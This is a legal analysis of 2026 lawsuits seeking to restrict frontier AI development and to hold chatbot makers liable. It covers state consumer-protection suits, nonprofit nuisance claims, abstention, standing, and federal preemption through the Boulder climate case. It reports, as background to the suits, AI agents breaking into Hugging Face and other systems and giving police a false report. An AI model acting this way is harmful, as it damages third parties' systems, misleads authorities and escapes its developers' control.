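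In its June complaint, Florida raised human extinction only as part of its defective design claim, and did not ask the court to stop new models. The state argued that OpenAI and Altman had warned that AI could cause extinction, and that this danger outweighed ChatGPT's benefits. This is a strange use of product liability law, because a design claim concerns the product the company sold, and the warnings are mostly about much more capable systems.

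Florida asked for much more after the July break-in at Hugging Face, filing a motion on September 28 for a temporary injunction, the state's term for a preliminary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in the state from using ChatGPT. It also wants the chatbot to stop using the first person and stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. As evidence of danger, the state cites the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempted hacks of American government websites.

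Florida also relies on OpenAI's support for a slowdown. It argues in its motion that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors do so that he could hear the Sirens safely. A court order could help a company that wants to slow down, since agreeing with its rivals to do so can lead to an antitrust suit. But a company can support a rule for everyone without agreeing to be the only one bound by it. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that safety policies should cover "the entire AI industry – not just one company", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

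OpenAI also said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. This makes an emergency order look less urgent, although a company can end a voluntary pause at any time. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

The motion has a legal weakness. A temporary order usually protects the plaintiff's ability to get the final order it has asked for, and OpenAI can point out that the June complaint did not mention new models. Florida could reply that the unfair practices it asked the court to forbid in that complaint include offering a dangerous product without adequate safety testing.

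The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that Florida's act covers conduct in "trade or commerce", defined as advertising, offering, providing or distributing goods and services. Training a model inside the company is not obviously any of these, and the model mainly responsible for the July break-in had never been on sale. A public nuisance claim fits the motion better, because the state does not have to show that OpenAI was selling anything. The Florida Attorney General defines a nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health", which is broad enough to include a cyberattack on a hospital. But in June the state described the nuisance as ChatGPT's effect on people in Florida, and it would need evidence that untested models threaten them too.

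Florida has a practical advantage over private plaintiffs. Plaintiffs who want an order before trial normally have to put up security, which a nonprofit might never be able to afford, but Florida's court rules let a judge excuse the state from doing so.

### Eight more states and the Meta settlement

Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had already written to OpenAI. According to the Iowa Attorney General, they told the company to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way". Such a letter has no legal force unless a court backs it up.

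On October 14, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in its own state courts (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). All but Arizona and West Virginia had signed the letter. The eight states allege that OpenAI broke their consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and sometimes encourages users to hurt themselves or others. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

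Some of the states also want to restrict models that improve themselves, unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Under such an order, OpenAI would have to prove that its models were aligned, so a judge would not have to decide when to end a halt. But there is no agreed test of alignment, so the order would work as a ban until someone could supply the proof. OpenAI could also object that it could not know what evidence would satisfy the judge.

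OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that its review of "misaligned models" has found nothing close to the July incident. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and the states' allegations may all predate it. An injunction is supposed to prevent future harm, so a company that has already fixed a problem has a good argument against one. The states reply that it is far from clear that the new version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of its protections did not work as intended.

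The states have a recent success to copy. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. It also promised stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, compared the new suits with the states' earlier joint litigation over opioids.

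The Meta settlement is a good model for the claims about teenagers, which also concern an existing product and users who say it has hurt them. It is a weaker model for the claims about self-improving AI, where the states want to prevent something that has not happened yet. Meta negotiated its safety measures, so no judge had to decide whether they were adequate. Negotiation could help the states, since OpenAI might accept outside testing in a settlement even if no judge would order it.

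### The November suits in California

The most ambitious of the 2026 suits began on November 12, when Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco's state trial court. The other plaintiffs were Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until early 2026. Another member of the legal team works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that had already sued OpenAI over the July break-in.

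The plaintiffs want an order barring the companies from further development of frontier models. Their only claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, and they allege that the companies' business practices create a public nuisance.

Besides the July break-in, the nonprofits allege that AI agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, gained access to an Australian government health database and gave Philadelphia police a false report. Much of the rest of their case relies on the companies' own statements, which a court can generally admit as evidence against them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could permanently destroy humanity. Amodei's estimate covers the whole future of AI, so it does not show how much any one company's next model adds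 to the danger.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not respond immediately. By mid-November no judge had ruled on it.

Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his suit against OpenAI. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without adequate monitoring and put growth ahead of safety. The nonprofits argue that nobody knows how to control the systems at all, while Bonta blames OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, a kind of carelessness that courts routinely handle. If he is right, better testing might be enough of a remedy, which would weaken the argument for a total halt.

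According to Johnson, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that the company is withholding the full list of incidents it knows about.

### Borrowing other laws

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". The word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs sue a business for breaking another law, even if that law does not let them sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff sue over alleged violations of the criminal ban on selling cigarettes to minors. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), it let customers sue over alleged violations of a federal banking law after Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law itself.

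Winning plaintiffs can get an injunction or their money back, but not damages. A judge decides the case without a jury. The law covers people who propose to act unlawfully as well as those who already have, which helps plaintiffs who are trying to prevent a disaster. *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) confirmed that a single plaintiff with standing can seek an order protecting the general public without bringing a class action.

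The nonprofits still need to find laws that the companies have broken. The main candidates depend on which alleged conduct the nonprofits rely on.

| Conduct alleged | Law to borrow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agents breaking into other organisations' computers | Federal and state computer-crime laws | Both require somebody to act knowingly or intentionally |
| An agent giving the police a false report | Laws against false reports | The person reporting normally has to know that the report is false |
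| Releasing models that could help people attack computers or make biological weapons | Negligence or product liability | Breaking judge-made rules is not usually "unlawful" in this sense |
| Training more capable models without a reliable way to control them | Public nuisance | Most of the harm is in the future |

The break-ins look like the best candidate because hacking is plainly illegal. Although California no longer lets defendants blame the AI, a plaintiff borrowing a criminal statute would still have to show that someone at the company had the required state of mind. The nonprofits would probably argue that a company knows more break-ins will follow if it keeps running agents after learning that they break into other people's systems.

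Even if they proved this, it would not automatically justify stopping all frontier development. A judge can make the orders necessary to prevent the unlawful practice, which here is hacking. The companies would say that they can prevent hacking by containing their agents properly. The nonprofits allege that, because no reliable method of control exists, the only way to prevent more break-ins is to stop building more capable models. Much of the case would therefore depend on how well containment works, a technical question on which the judge could hear experts.

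Public nuisance is closer to what the nonprofits fear. In California it is a crime as well as a civil wrong, so a plaintiff can use it as the statutory violation underlying a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The nuisance statutes cover conditions that harm health or interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and that affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Ordinarily, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special harm that the rest of the public did not. The Unfair Competition Law offers a way around this requirement because it has its own standing rule.

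The nonprofits need to show a harm that is both public and likely. The hacks have already happened, but they mostly hurt particular organisations, which could sue for themselves. A catastrophe would affect everyone, and judges can stop a nuisance before it starts if the harm is sufficiently probable, but the probability of an AI catastrophe is, again, hard to estimate. The nonprofits could argue that the hacks are early examples of the same loss of control that would lead to a catastrophe. That argument would be more convincing if they could show that the incidents were becoming more serious as the models improved.

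The nonprofits could also argue that the companies' conduct is "unfair", which does not require showing that it broke another law. California's appeal courts disagree about what "unfair" means in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm from a practice against its usefulness, and others require a connection to a policy in a statute or the constitution. The weighing test would help the nonprofits because a catastrophe would do so much harm, but the companies would point to AI's benefits for medical research and economic growth.

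In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a judge cannot call something unfair if the legislature has permitted it. AI companies may argue that California's 2025 law on frontier AI permits training, since the legislature presumably expected training to happen when it required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But *Cel-Tech* also distinguishes between making an activity lawful and merely not forbidding it, and requiring reports about an activity is not the same as permitting it.

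### Lost money or property

Before 2004 almost anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some law firms used it to threaten large numbers of small businesses, such as car repair shops and restaurants, over minor violations and collect settlements. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" as a result of the unfair practice. Public prosecutors, including the attorney general, are exempt from this requirement.

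Fear of an AI catastrophe does not meet this requirement because it is not a loss of money. But the loss can be very small, and the plaintiff does not have to recover it. The California Supreme Court held in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) that people could sue a lock company if they had bought its locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label and would not have bought them otherwise.

The nonprofits' best precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to the health insurer Aetna's policy of discouraging doctors from referring patients outside its network. Its staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors about it. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that diverting staff time can count as losing money or property if the organisation is responding to a threat to its genuine, existing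 mission and the expense is separate from the cost of suing.

Suppose an employee of one of the nonprofits spent a week helping schools protect themselves from AI agents. Her salary for that week would probably count as a loss. If she spent the next week collecting examples of hacks for the complaint, that week's salary would not count, because she was preparing the lawsuit. A group founded to bring the case would have trouble showing that it had a mission before the lawsuit.

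The loss must also result from the practice the nonprofits want to stop. If an organisation spent money because chatbots gave children dangerous advice, its loss came from products already on the market, so it may not be able to challenge the training of new models. Spending caused by the July break-in would be a good basis for suing OpenAI but not necessarily Meta. To keep all five companies in the case, for each company, at least one nonprofit must have spent money because of something that company did.

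The companies will probably also cite the U.S. Supreme Court's 2024 abortion drug ruling, which held that an organisation cannot give itself standing just by spending money. That ruling does not bind California judges interpreting a California statute. But Proposition 64 expressly referred to the federal Constitution's standing requirements, so the companies can argue that *Aetna*, decided in 2023, is out of date. The nonprofits can reply that voters in 2004 could not have adopted a federal ruling from 2024. California's lower courts must follow *Aetna* until the state Supreme Court reconsiders the question, so the nonprofits should get past this stage if their accounts show the right kind of spending.

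### Would the judge become the industry's regulator?

In California, a plaintiff with standing and a valid claim can still lose because of equitable abstention, a doctrine meant to keep courts from acting as an industry's regulator. It applies to equitable remedies such as injunctions, which judges have some discretion to refuse, but not to damages.

*California Grocers Association v. Bank of America* (1994) shows what worried the courts. A trial judge ruled that the bank's $3 fee for returned cheques was too high and capped it at $1.73 for ten years. The appeal court reversed the order because it thought the legislature or a regulator should set bank fees. If judges controlled this fee, they could soon be asked to control all bank fees.

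The leading case on abstention is *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001). PacifiCare, a health insurer, paid an intermediary a fixed sum for each patient, and the intermediary went bankrupt without paying a hospital what it owed. The hospital's owner sued PacifiCare, arguing that the arrangement had unfairly shifted too much risk onto the intermediary. To fix the problem, the court would have had to decide how much insurers should pay such intermediaries and how closely to supervise them. The court declined to do so, saying that courts should not use the Unfair Competition Law to regulate the industry.

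In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), the court refused to decide whether a chain of nursing homes had provided the minimum hours of nursing required by state law, because it considered the calculation a task for the health department. Later courts have been more willing to enforce clear rules. In *Shuts v. Covenant Holdco* (2012), another appeal court allowed a similar case to go ahead because a different statute gave nursing-home residents a right to sue. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), where the parents of an autistic child challenged an insurer's refusal to cover certain therapies, the court thought that interpreting a contract and a statute was ordinary work for a judge.

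From cases like these, courts have drawn three main reasons to abstain: the requested order would make the judge do an agency's job, the case would require the judge to settle complex economic policy, or the order would be hard to supervise and a more effective remedy is available elsewhere.

The companies can make a strong argument from the second reason. Besides working out what a halt covers and when to lift it, the judge would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against whatever the country would lose by falling behind China. The Claims Journal article says that the Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation for fear of falling behind. *Grocers* involved one fee at one bank, whereas the nonprofits want to stop the main research programme of five companies.

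The nonprofits can answer that judges who abstain usually have a regulator to defer to, as in the PacifiCare and nursing home cases. No agency has the power to license frontier models or order a developer to stop training one, so the "more effective remedy" in the third reason does not exist. If the court abstains, the companies will keep deciding for themselves how much risk to impose on everyone else. Waiting for the legislature to create such a remedy is normally acceptable because people can get compensation for any harm in the meantime, but compensation would not help if most of the population died.

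The companies could reply that California chose not to create a regulator. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and to be able to shut their models down. Under the 2025 law that followed, the state's emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents and the attorney general can seek penalties, but the law creates no licensing system. The nonprofits want a judge to impose something stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed. The nonprofits can respond that a veto does not make anything lawful, and that the legislature also chose to enact the Unfair Competition Law, which is worded broadly because nobody could list in advance every harmful thing a business might do.

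The law has no settled category for machines that design better machines, an idea I.J. Good wrote about, but a judge can decide most of this dispute without inventing one.

Good, a British mathematician, described in 1965 what the states now call self-improving models. Judges abstain from policy questions such as whether a company should be allowed to build them. Courts are much more used to deciding whether the company let its agents break into other people's computers and whether it took reasonable steps to prevent that.

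I think a request for a total halt would probably fail on the second reason for abstaining, even without a regulator to defer to, because a judge would have to settle the policy question to grant it. An order requiring the companies to contain their agents during testing would give the nonprofits much less than they want, but it would be easier to defend, particularly if they could tie it to the computer-crime laws.

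Public prosecutors have a better chance of avoiding abstention. In *Blue Cross of California v. Superior Court* (2009), the Los Angeles city attorney sued a health insurer for cancelling people's policies after they got sick. The company argued that the court should leave the matter to the insurer's state regulator, but the appeal court let the case go ahead. California's abstention doctrine does not bind the judge in Highlands County. Courts elsewhere can pause a case to let an agency consider it first, but only if the agency has authority over the question.

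Bonta's complaint about the subpoenas is the easiest for a judge to decide, because courts routinely order companies to hand over records and can do so without a view on how fast AI should develop. If OpenAI had to produce the full list of incidents and the records became public, other plaintiffs might eventually get better evidence of whether the break-ins were becoming more serious.

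## When federal law overrides state claims

A developer that loses all its arguments about standing, remedies and abstention can still defeat a lawsuit in state court by showing that federal law overrides the claim. Bomboy (2026), in *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term*, traces this defence to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which binds state judges to federal law regardless of their own state's law. OpenAI kept this defence when a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court.

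Federal law can remove a claim through displacement or preemption. Displacement happens when a federal statute replaces judge-made federal law on the same subject. Preemption happens when federal law overrides state law. Displacement is much easier to prove, because federal judges make law only to fill gaps that Congress has left, and they stop once Congress deals with the subject. States have their own authority, so judges usually want clear evidence that Congress meant to override state law. Congress can override it by saying so outright, by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, or by passing a law that a state rule contradicts or obstructs.

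### How climate plaintiffs lost their federal claim

Federal judges have long made their own law for pollution that crosses state borders. In 1907 the Supreme Court sided with Georgia against two Tennessee copper companies whose sulphur fumes were killing its forests. The states in *Connecticut v. American Electric Power* relied on that tradition when they asked a judge to cap emissions from power plants.

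The states lost in 2011 because the Clean Air Act already let the Environmental Protection Agency limit power plants' carbon dioxide emissions. The EPA had not yet set limits for existing plants, and the states argued that they should keep their claim until it did. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the Court that Congress had displaced the judge-made federal law behind the claim by giving the agency the decision, and that this held even if the agency decided not to regulate. She added that a trial judge cannot commission scientific studies or invite public comment, and that judges in different districts might set different caps.

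The villagers of Kivalina argued that their case was different because they wanted money to move their homes, not a cap on emissions. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that when Congress displaces a right to sue, it displaces every remedy that goes with it. The Clean Air Act does not compensate people for lost land, so the village had no federal claim left. Judge Philip Pro noted in a separate opinion that the village could still sue under state law, unless federal law preempted that too.

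The Supreme Court had left that question open in 2011, so climate plaintiffs moved to state law and state courts. They also began suing the companies that produce fossil fuels instead of power companies and carmakers. In Suncor Energy's *Brief for the Petitioners* (2026), the oil companies count nearly 60 state and local governments that have sued this way.

### Boulder against Exxon and Suncor

In April 2018, the city of Boulder, Colorado, and the surrounding county sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, which runs Colorado's only two oil refineries. They allege that the companies sold fossil fuels at levels they knew would alter the climate, while hiding the danger. They want the companies to pay a share of what wildfires, floods, droughts and heatwaves cost the city and county.

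The two sides spent the first five years arguing about which court should hear the case. The companies moved it to federal court, a federal judge sent it back, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in 2023. The state trial judge then let claims for nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and conspiracy proceed, but dismissed the claim under Colorado's consumer protection law because Boulder had not described the alleged deception in enough detail.

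Colorado's Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to two on May 12, 2025. It held that the Clean Air Act did not preempt the claims because Boulder was suing producers for damages, not trying to regulate emissions. The court expressed no opinion on the "ultimate viability" of the claims, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

The majority and the dissenters disagreed about what happens to state law after Congress displaces judge-made federal law. The majority thought the displaced federal law could no longer block anything, so a judge should ask only whether the Clean Air Act itself overrides the state claim. Justice Samour, dissenting, thought states had never had the power to apply their own law to pollution from other states. On that view, Boulder had to show that the Act authorised its claims, and it does not.

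Samour's approach has the strange consequence that victims of interstate pollution, who had a federal claim until Congress passed a statute that offers them no compensation, now have no claim under any law. A federal appeals court accepted this result in 2021 when it rejected New York City's suit against Chevron and other oil companies. Hawaii's highest court did not accept that result, and in 2023 it allowed Honolulu's suit. Unlike the courts in Colorado and Hawaii, a Maryland trial judge dismissed Baltimore's suit in July 2024, reasoning that the city was trying to regulate global emissions indirectly by calling the case one about deception.

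### Pollution or deception

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear the companies' appeal. The companies mainly argue that the Constitution's structure prevents any state from applying its law to pollution that crosses borders, because the states are equal and none may govern the others. They also argue that suits over foreign emissions interfere with the federal government's control of foreign affairs, and that the Clean Air Act preempts Boulder's claims even if the Constitution does not bar them.

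The Trump administration supports them. The United States (2026) argues that a state cannot do this, just as Oregon could not penalise cruise lines around the world for spreading pandemics that strain its hospitals. The government adds that it has opposed international schemes to make polluters pay for climate damage, and that local juries would impose such a scheme.

Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at UCLA, argues against preemption in Legal Planet's *Guide to Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. The Clean Air Act expressly preserves some state authority and has no clause barring suits for damages. He relies on *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that state law could support punitive damages for the plutonium contamination of a nuclear worker, even though the federal government controlled nuclear safety. Camacho infers that the Clean Air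 Act, which leaves the states more room, cannot bar Boulder's claims.

Jonathan Adler wants judges to stay out of constitutional climate claims but accepts the use of nuisance law against pollution. He also filed a brief against preemption.

*International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987) is a harder precedent for Boulder. Vermont landowners sued a New York paper mill for polluting a lake that the two states share. The Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act barred them from using Vermont's nuisance law but let them use New York's, because the pollution started there. Camacho thinks the case helps Boulder because it preserved a state-law remedy, but that remedy came from the state where the pollution started, and nearly all the emissions that warm Colorado start somewhere else.

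Boulder answers that it is suing over deception and production. Its lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices on October 5 that the case "is not about emissions". That argument is weaker now that the consumer protection claim is no longer in the case, because the remaining claims all depend on somebody burning the fuel.

Several justices nevertheless doubted the constitutional argument. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan asked the companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, for the text and precedent behind it. *The Supreme Court justices weren’t buying some of Big Oil’s arguments* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Kagan also compared the suit to the 1990s tobacco litigation, and that Chief Justice Roberts was "not quite sure what makes this situation different" from other cases about harm across state lines. Justice Kavanaugh,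 by contrast, saw a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about interstate air and water pollution. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* also reported doubts among the justices about whether such suits can succeed at all.

The Clean Air Act argument has become awkward for the administration. In February 2026, the EPA repealed its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases and said it lacked authority to regulate them. The government is therefore arguing that the Act leaves the EPA in charge of a problem the agency now declines to regulate. Ginsburg reasoned in 2011 that an agency may decline to regulate, but she assumed that it had the power to do so.

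### Whether the Supreme Court can decide yet

The justices also asked whether the Court has jurisdiction to hear the case, a question the companies had not raised. A federal statute lets the Court review only "final" judgments of state courts, and Boulder's case has not gone to trial.

The companies answer that they brought a separate proceeding in Colorado's Supreme Court, which ended when that court ruled. In *Atlantic Richfield v. Christian* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the same argument about a similar procedure in Montana. The companies also rely on an exception for cases where waiting would seriously damage an important federal policy.

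The Supreme Court may also lack constitutional authority to decide the case. Boulder did not need federal standing to sue in Colorado, but the Supreme Court can act only if someone has an injury that meets federal standing requirements. In *ASARCO v. Kadish*, the Court found that the state court's judgment against the defendants could be that injury. Exxon and Suncor have only lost an early motion, and Shanmugam acknowledged at argument that their only harm so far was having to keep paying lawyers. Justice Sotomayor seemed unimpressed, and Justice Thomas, who seldom agrees with her, also questioned both sides about jurisdiction.

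The U.S. Supreme Court's docket listed no decision in *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* (2025) as of November 26, 2026. Justice Alito, who owns shares in another oil company, withdrew a week before the argument, so the companies need five of the remaining eight votes. A four-to-four split would leave Colorado's ruling in place without setting a precedent for other states. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* predicts a ruling by mid-2027.

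The federal government has also tried to stop climate suits before they start. In April 2025 the Justice Department sued Hawaii and Michigan to prevent them from suing oil companies, but Hawaii filed its suit the next day. A federal judge dismissed the case against Hawaii in April 2026. The administration has brought similar cases against Vermont and Minnesota, so it could also sue a state that asks its courts to restrict AI.

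### What could override a state claim about AI

No federal statute gives an agency general authority over frontier AI models the way the Clean Air Act gives the EPA authority over air pollution. A developer that argues federal law preempts a state claim therefore has to rely on some other federal law.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also directed officials to list burdensome state laws and to use federal broadband money as leverage against the states that pass them. The order does not itself change state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to force Texas courts to reopen criminal cases, even to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The task force has to persuade judges that a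 state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. It also targets laws written for AI, while most of the suits against developers rely on nuisance, negligence and consumer protection law, which apply to every business.

Congress could preempt state claims at any time by passing a new statute. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills by mid-September. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft that would override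 state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft had become law by early December.

The wording of such a statute would determine which lawsuits could proceed. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat's propeller killed his wife. Federal law barred states from enforcing their own boat safety "law or regulation", and all nine justices held that this did not cover an ordinary claim for damages. By the same reasoning, the House draft would probably stop California from enforcing parts of its 2025 law on frontier AI but would not block negligence claims. It is less clear whether the draft would block an injunction against training new models, since a developer could argue that the judge was using a general law to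 target development.

*Sprietsma* also helps plaintiffs in the meantime. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them, and the engine maker argued that this left no room for state law. The Court disagreed because the agency had not decided that boats should go without guards. Congress's failure to regulate AI is even weaker evidence that it wants nobody else to do so.

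**Foreign affairs.** In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Nazi era. The law conflicted with the President's agreements with Germany and other countries on how to settle those claims. A developer could cite the case if the President signed an agreement on frontier AI and a state judge then imposed stricter limits. Today a developer would have to rely on a general policy of staying ahead of China, which is much vaguer.

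**National commerce.** Judges have read the Constitution's clause on interstate commerce as limiting what states can do to each other's businesses. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although farms in other states produced nearly all of it. A state can usually set conditions on what companies sell there. Florida goes further in its motion against OpenAI by asking a Florida judge to restrict what the company develops in California, even if it never sells the result in Florida.

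The San Francisco nonprofits are better placed because they rely on California law, and four of the five groups of defendants have their headquarters there. In the terms of *Ouellette*, that is the law of the state where the danger starts.

### If Boulder wins

The Supreme Court seems slightly more likely than not to let Boulder's case continue, although it may do so by finding that it lacks jurisdiction. A jurisdictional ruling would give AI plaintiffs no new argument on preemption, but it would help them in practice. A developer that lost an early motion in state court would usually have to wait until the case ended before taking a federal defence to the Supreme Court. Meanwhile, the plaintiffs could demand its internal documents and question its staff under oath.

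A ruling for Boulder on the merits would matter more. If state law can reach the worldwide sale of oil despite a detailed federal statute on emissions, it could presumably also reach AI, which has no such statute. The ruling would mainly help people and governments seeking money, such as a city suing because an AI agent destroyed its hospital records. It would also help the eight states' claims that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT.

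The nonprofits seeking a halt would gain less. Boulder defends its suit by arguing that damages do not regulate anyone, but a court order that five companies stop developing models plainly would regulate them. *Silkwood* has the same limit. The Court allowed punitive damages against a nuclear company under state law, but it had held a year earlier that states could not regulate nuclear safety.

### If the oil companies win

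A win for the companies under the Clean Air Act would hardly affect AI cases. If the justices ruled for them on foreign-affairs grounds instead, AI developers could argue that a court-ordered halt would interfere with negotiations or with competition against China. That argument would not apply to claims by teenagers harmed by a chatbot.

The constitutional argument is the main threat to AI plaintiffs. Camacho warns that its logic might extend to other harms that cross borders, and an AI catastrophe would cross all of them. Florida's motion and the other states' requests to restrict self-improving models would be most vulnerable, because each would have one state controlling research done elsewhere because of a danger to the whole world. The San Francisco suit could survive longer, but the companies would argue that California was setting policy for the whole world. Claims over a particular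 break-in, or over what a chatbot told a child in Iowa, would probably survive, since states have always handled injuries to identifiable residents.

Some states may regret the positions they took. In May, Alabama and 25 other states filed a brief supporting the oil companies, three months before Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Public Citizen, one of the San Francisco plaintiffs, filed a brief supporting Boulder.

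A broad win for the oil companies could also revive the kind of claim that the states lost in 2011. The companies argue that state law cannot govern interstate pollution because federal judge-made law did so until Congress replaced it. Congress has passed no such replacement for AI. If AI risks are also too interstate for state law, a state could ask a federal court to treat dangerous development as a nuisance under federal judge-made law, as Georgia did with the copper fumes. The state would still need standing, and modern judges are reluctant to extend that kind of law to new subjects. If a court did accept the claim, a later statute giving an agency power over frontier models would probably displace it, even before the agency wrote any rules.

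## Liability for harm already done and for harm spread across many people

Courts are most comfortable when one injured person sues the maker of one product for money. The plaintiff clearly has standing, and the judge does not have to supervise anybody or decide how fast AI should develop. AI developers already face many claims of this kind, mostly over conversations between chatbots and vulnerable people. Liability law works much less well when an AI system does a little harm to each of millions of people, or when the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for.

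### Injuries from chatbots

Megan Garcia brought the best-known case after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to fictional characters generated by the app Character.AI. According to Courthouse News, she sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, a major investor, for wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair business practices. She asked for safety measures as well as money.

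The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. It cited cases that families had lost after blaming suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) recounts. Legal Newsline quotes her remark that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together" by a language model are speech. She dismissed a claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

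Conway's ruling on speech was narrower than some headlines implied. Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* notes that she was not prepared to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", and that she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised even this narrow ruling as a mistake. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, so the company could not simply take the question to a higher court.

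She also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The distinction matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, while a publisher usually cannot. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the information in a book is not a product, in a case brought by two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia.

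Another family's claim falls close to that line. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. OpenAI could compare the schedule to the mushroom book, and the parents could answer that no book works out a new dose for a particular patient.

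Garcia's case will not resolve these points, because Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

Suits against OpenAI have multiplied. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers one by a bereaved mother who blames the chatbot's design. In July 2026 a disabled man with bipolar disorder alleged that the chatbot had encouraged the manic thinking that led to his suicide attempt (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). In October the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five private complaints in one week, besides the eight state consumer-protection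 suits. Each plaintiff will have to prove that the chatbot's design helped cause the injury, which is hard when the victim was already ill, but juries regularly decide such questions in medical cases.

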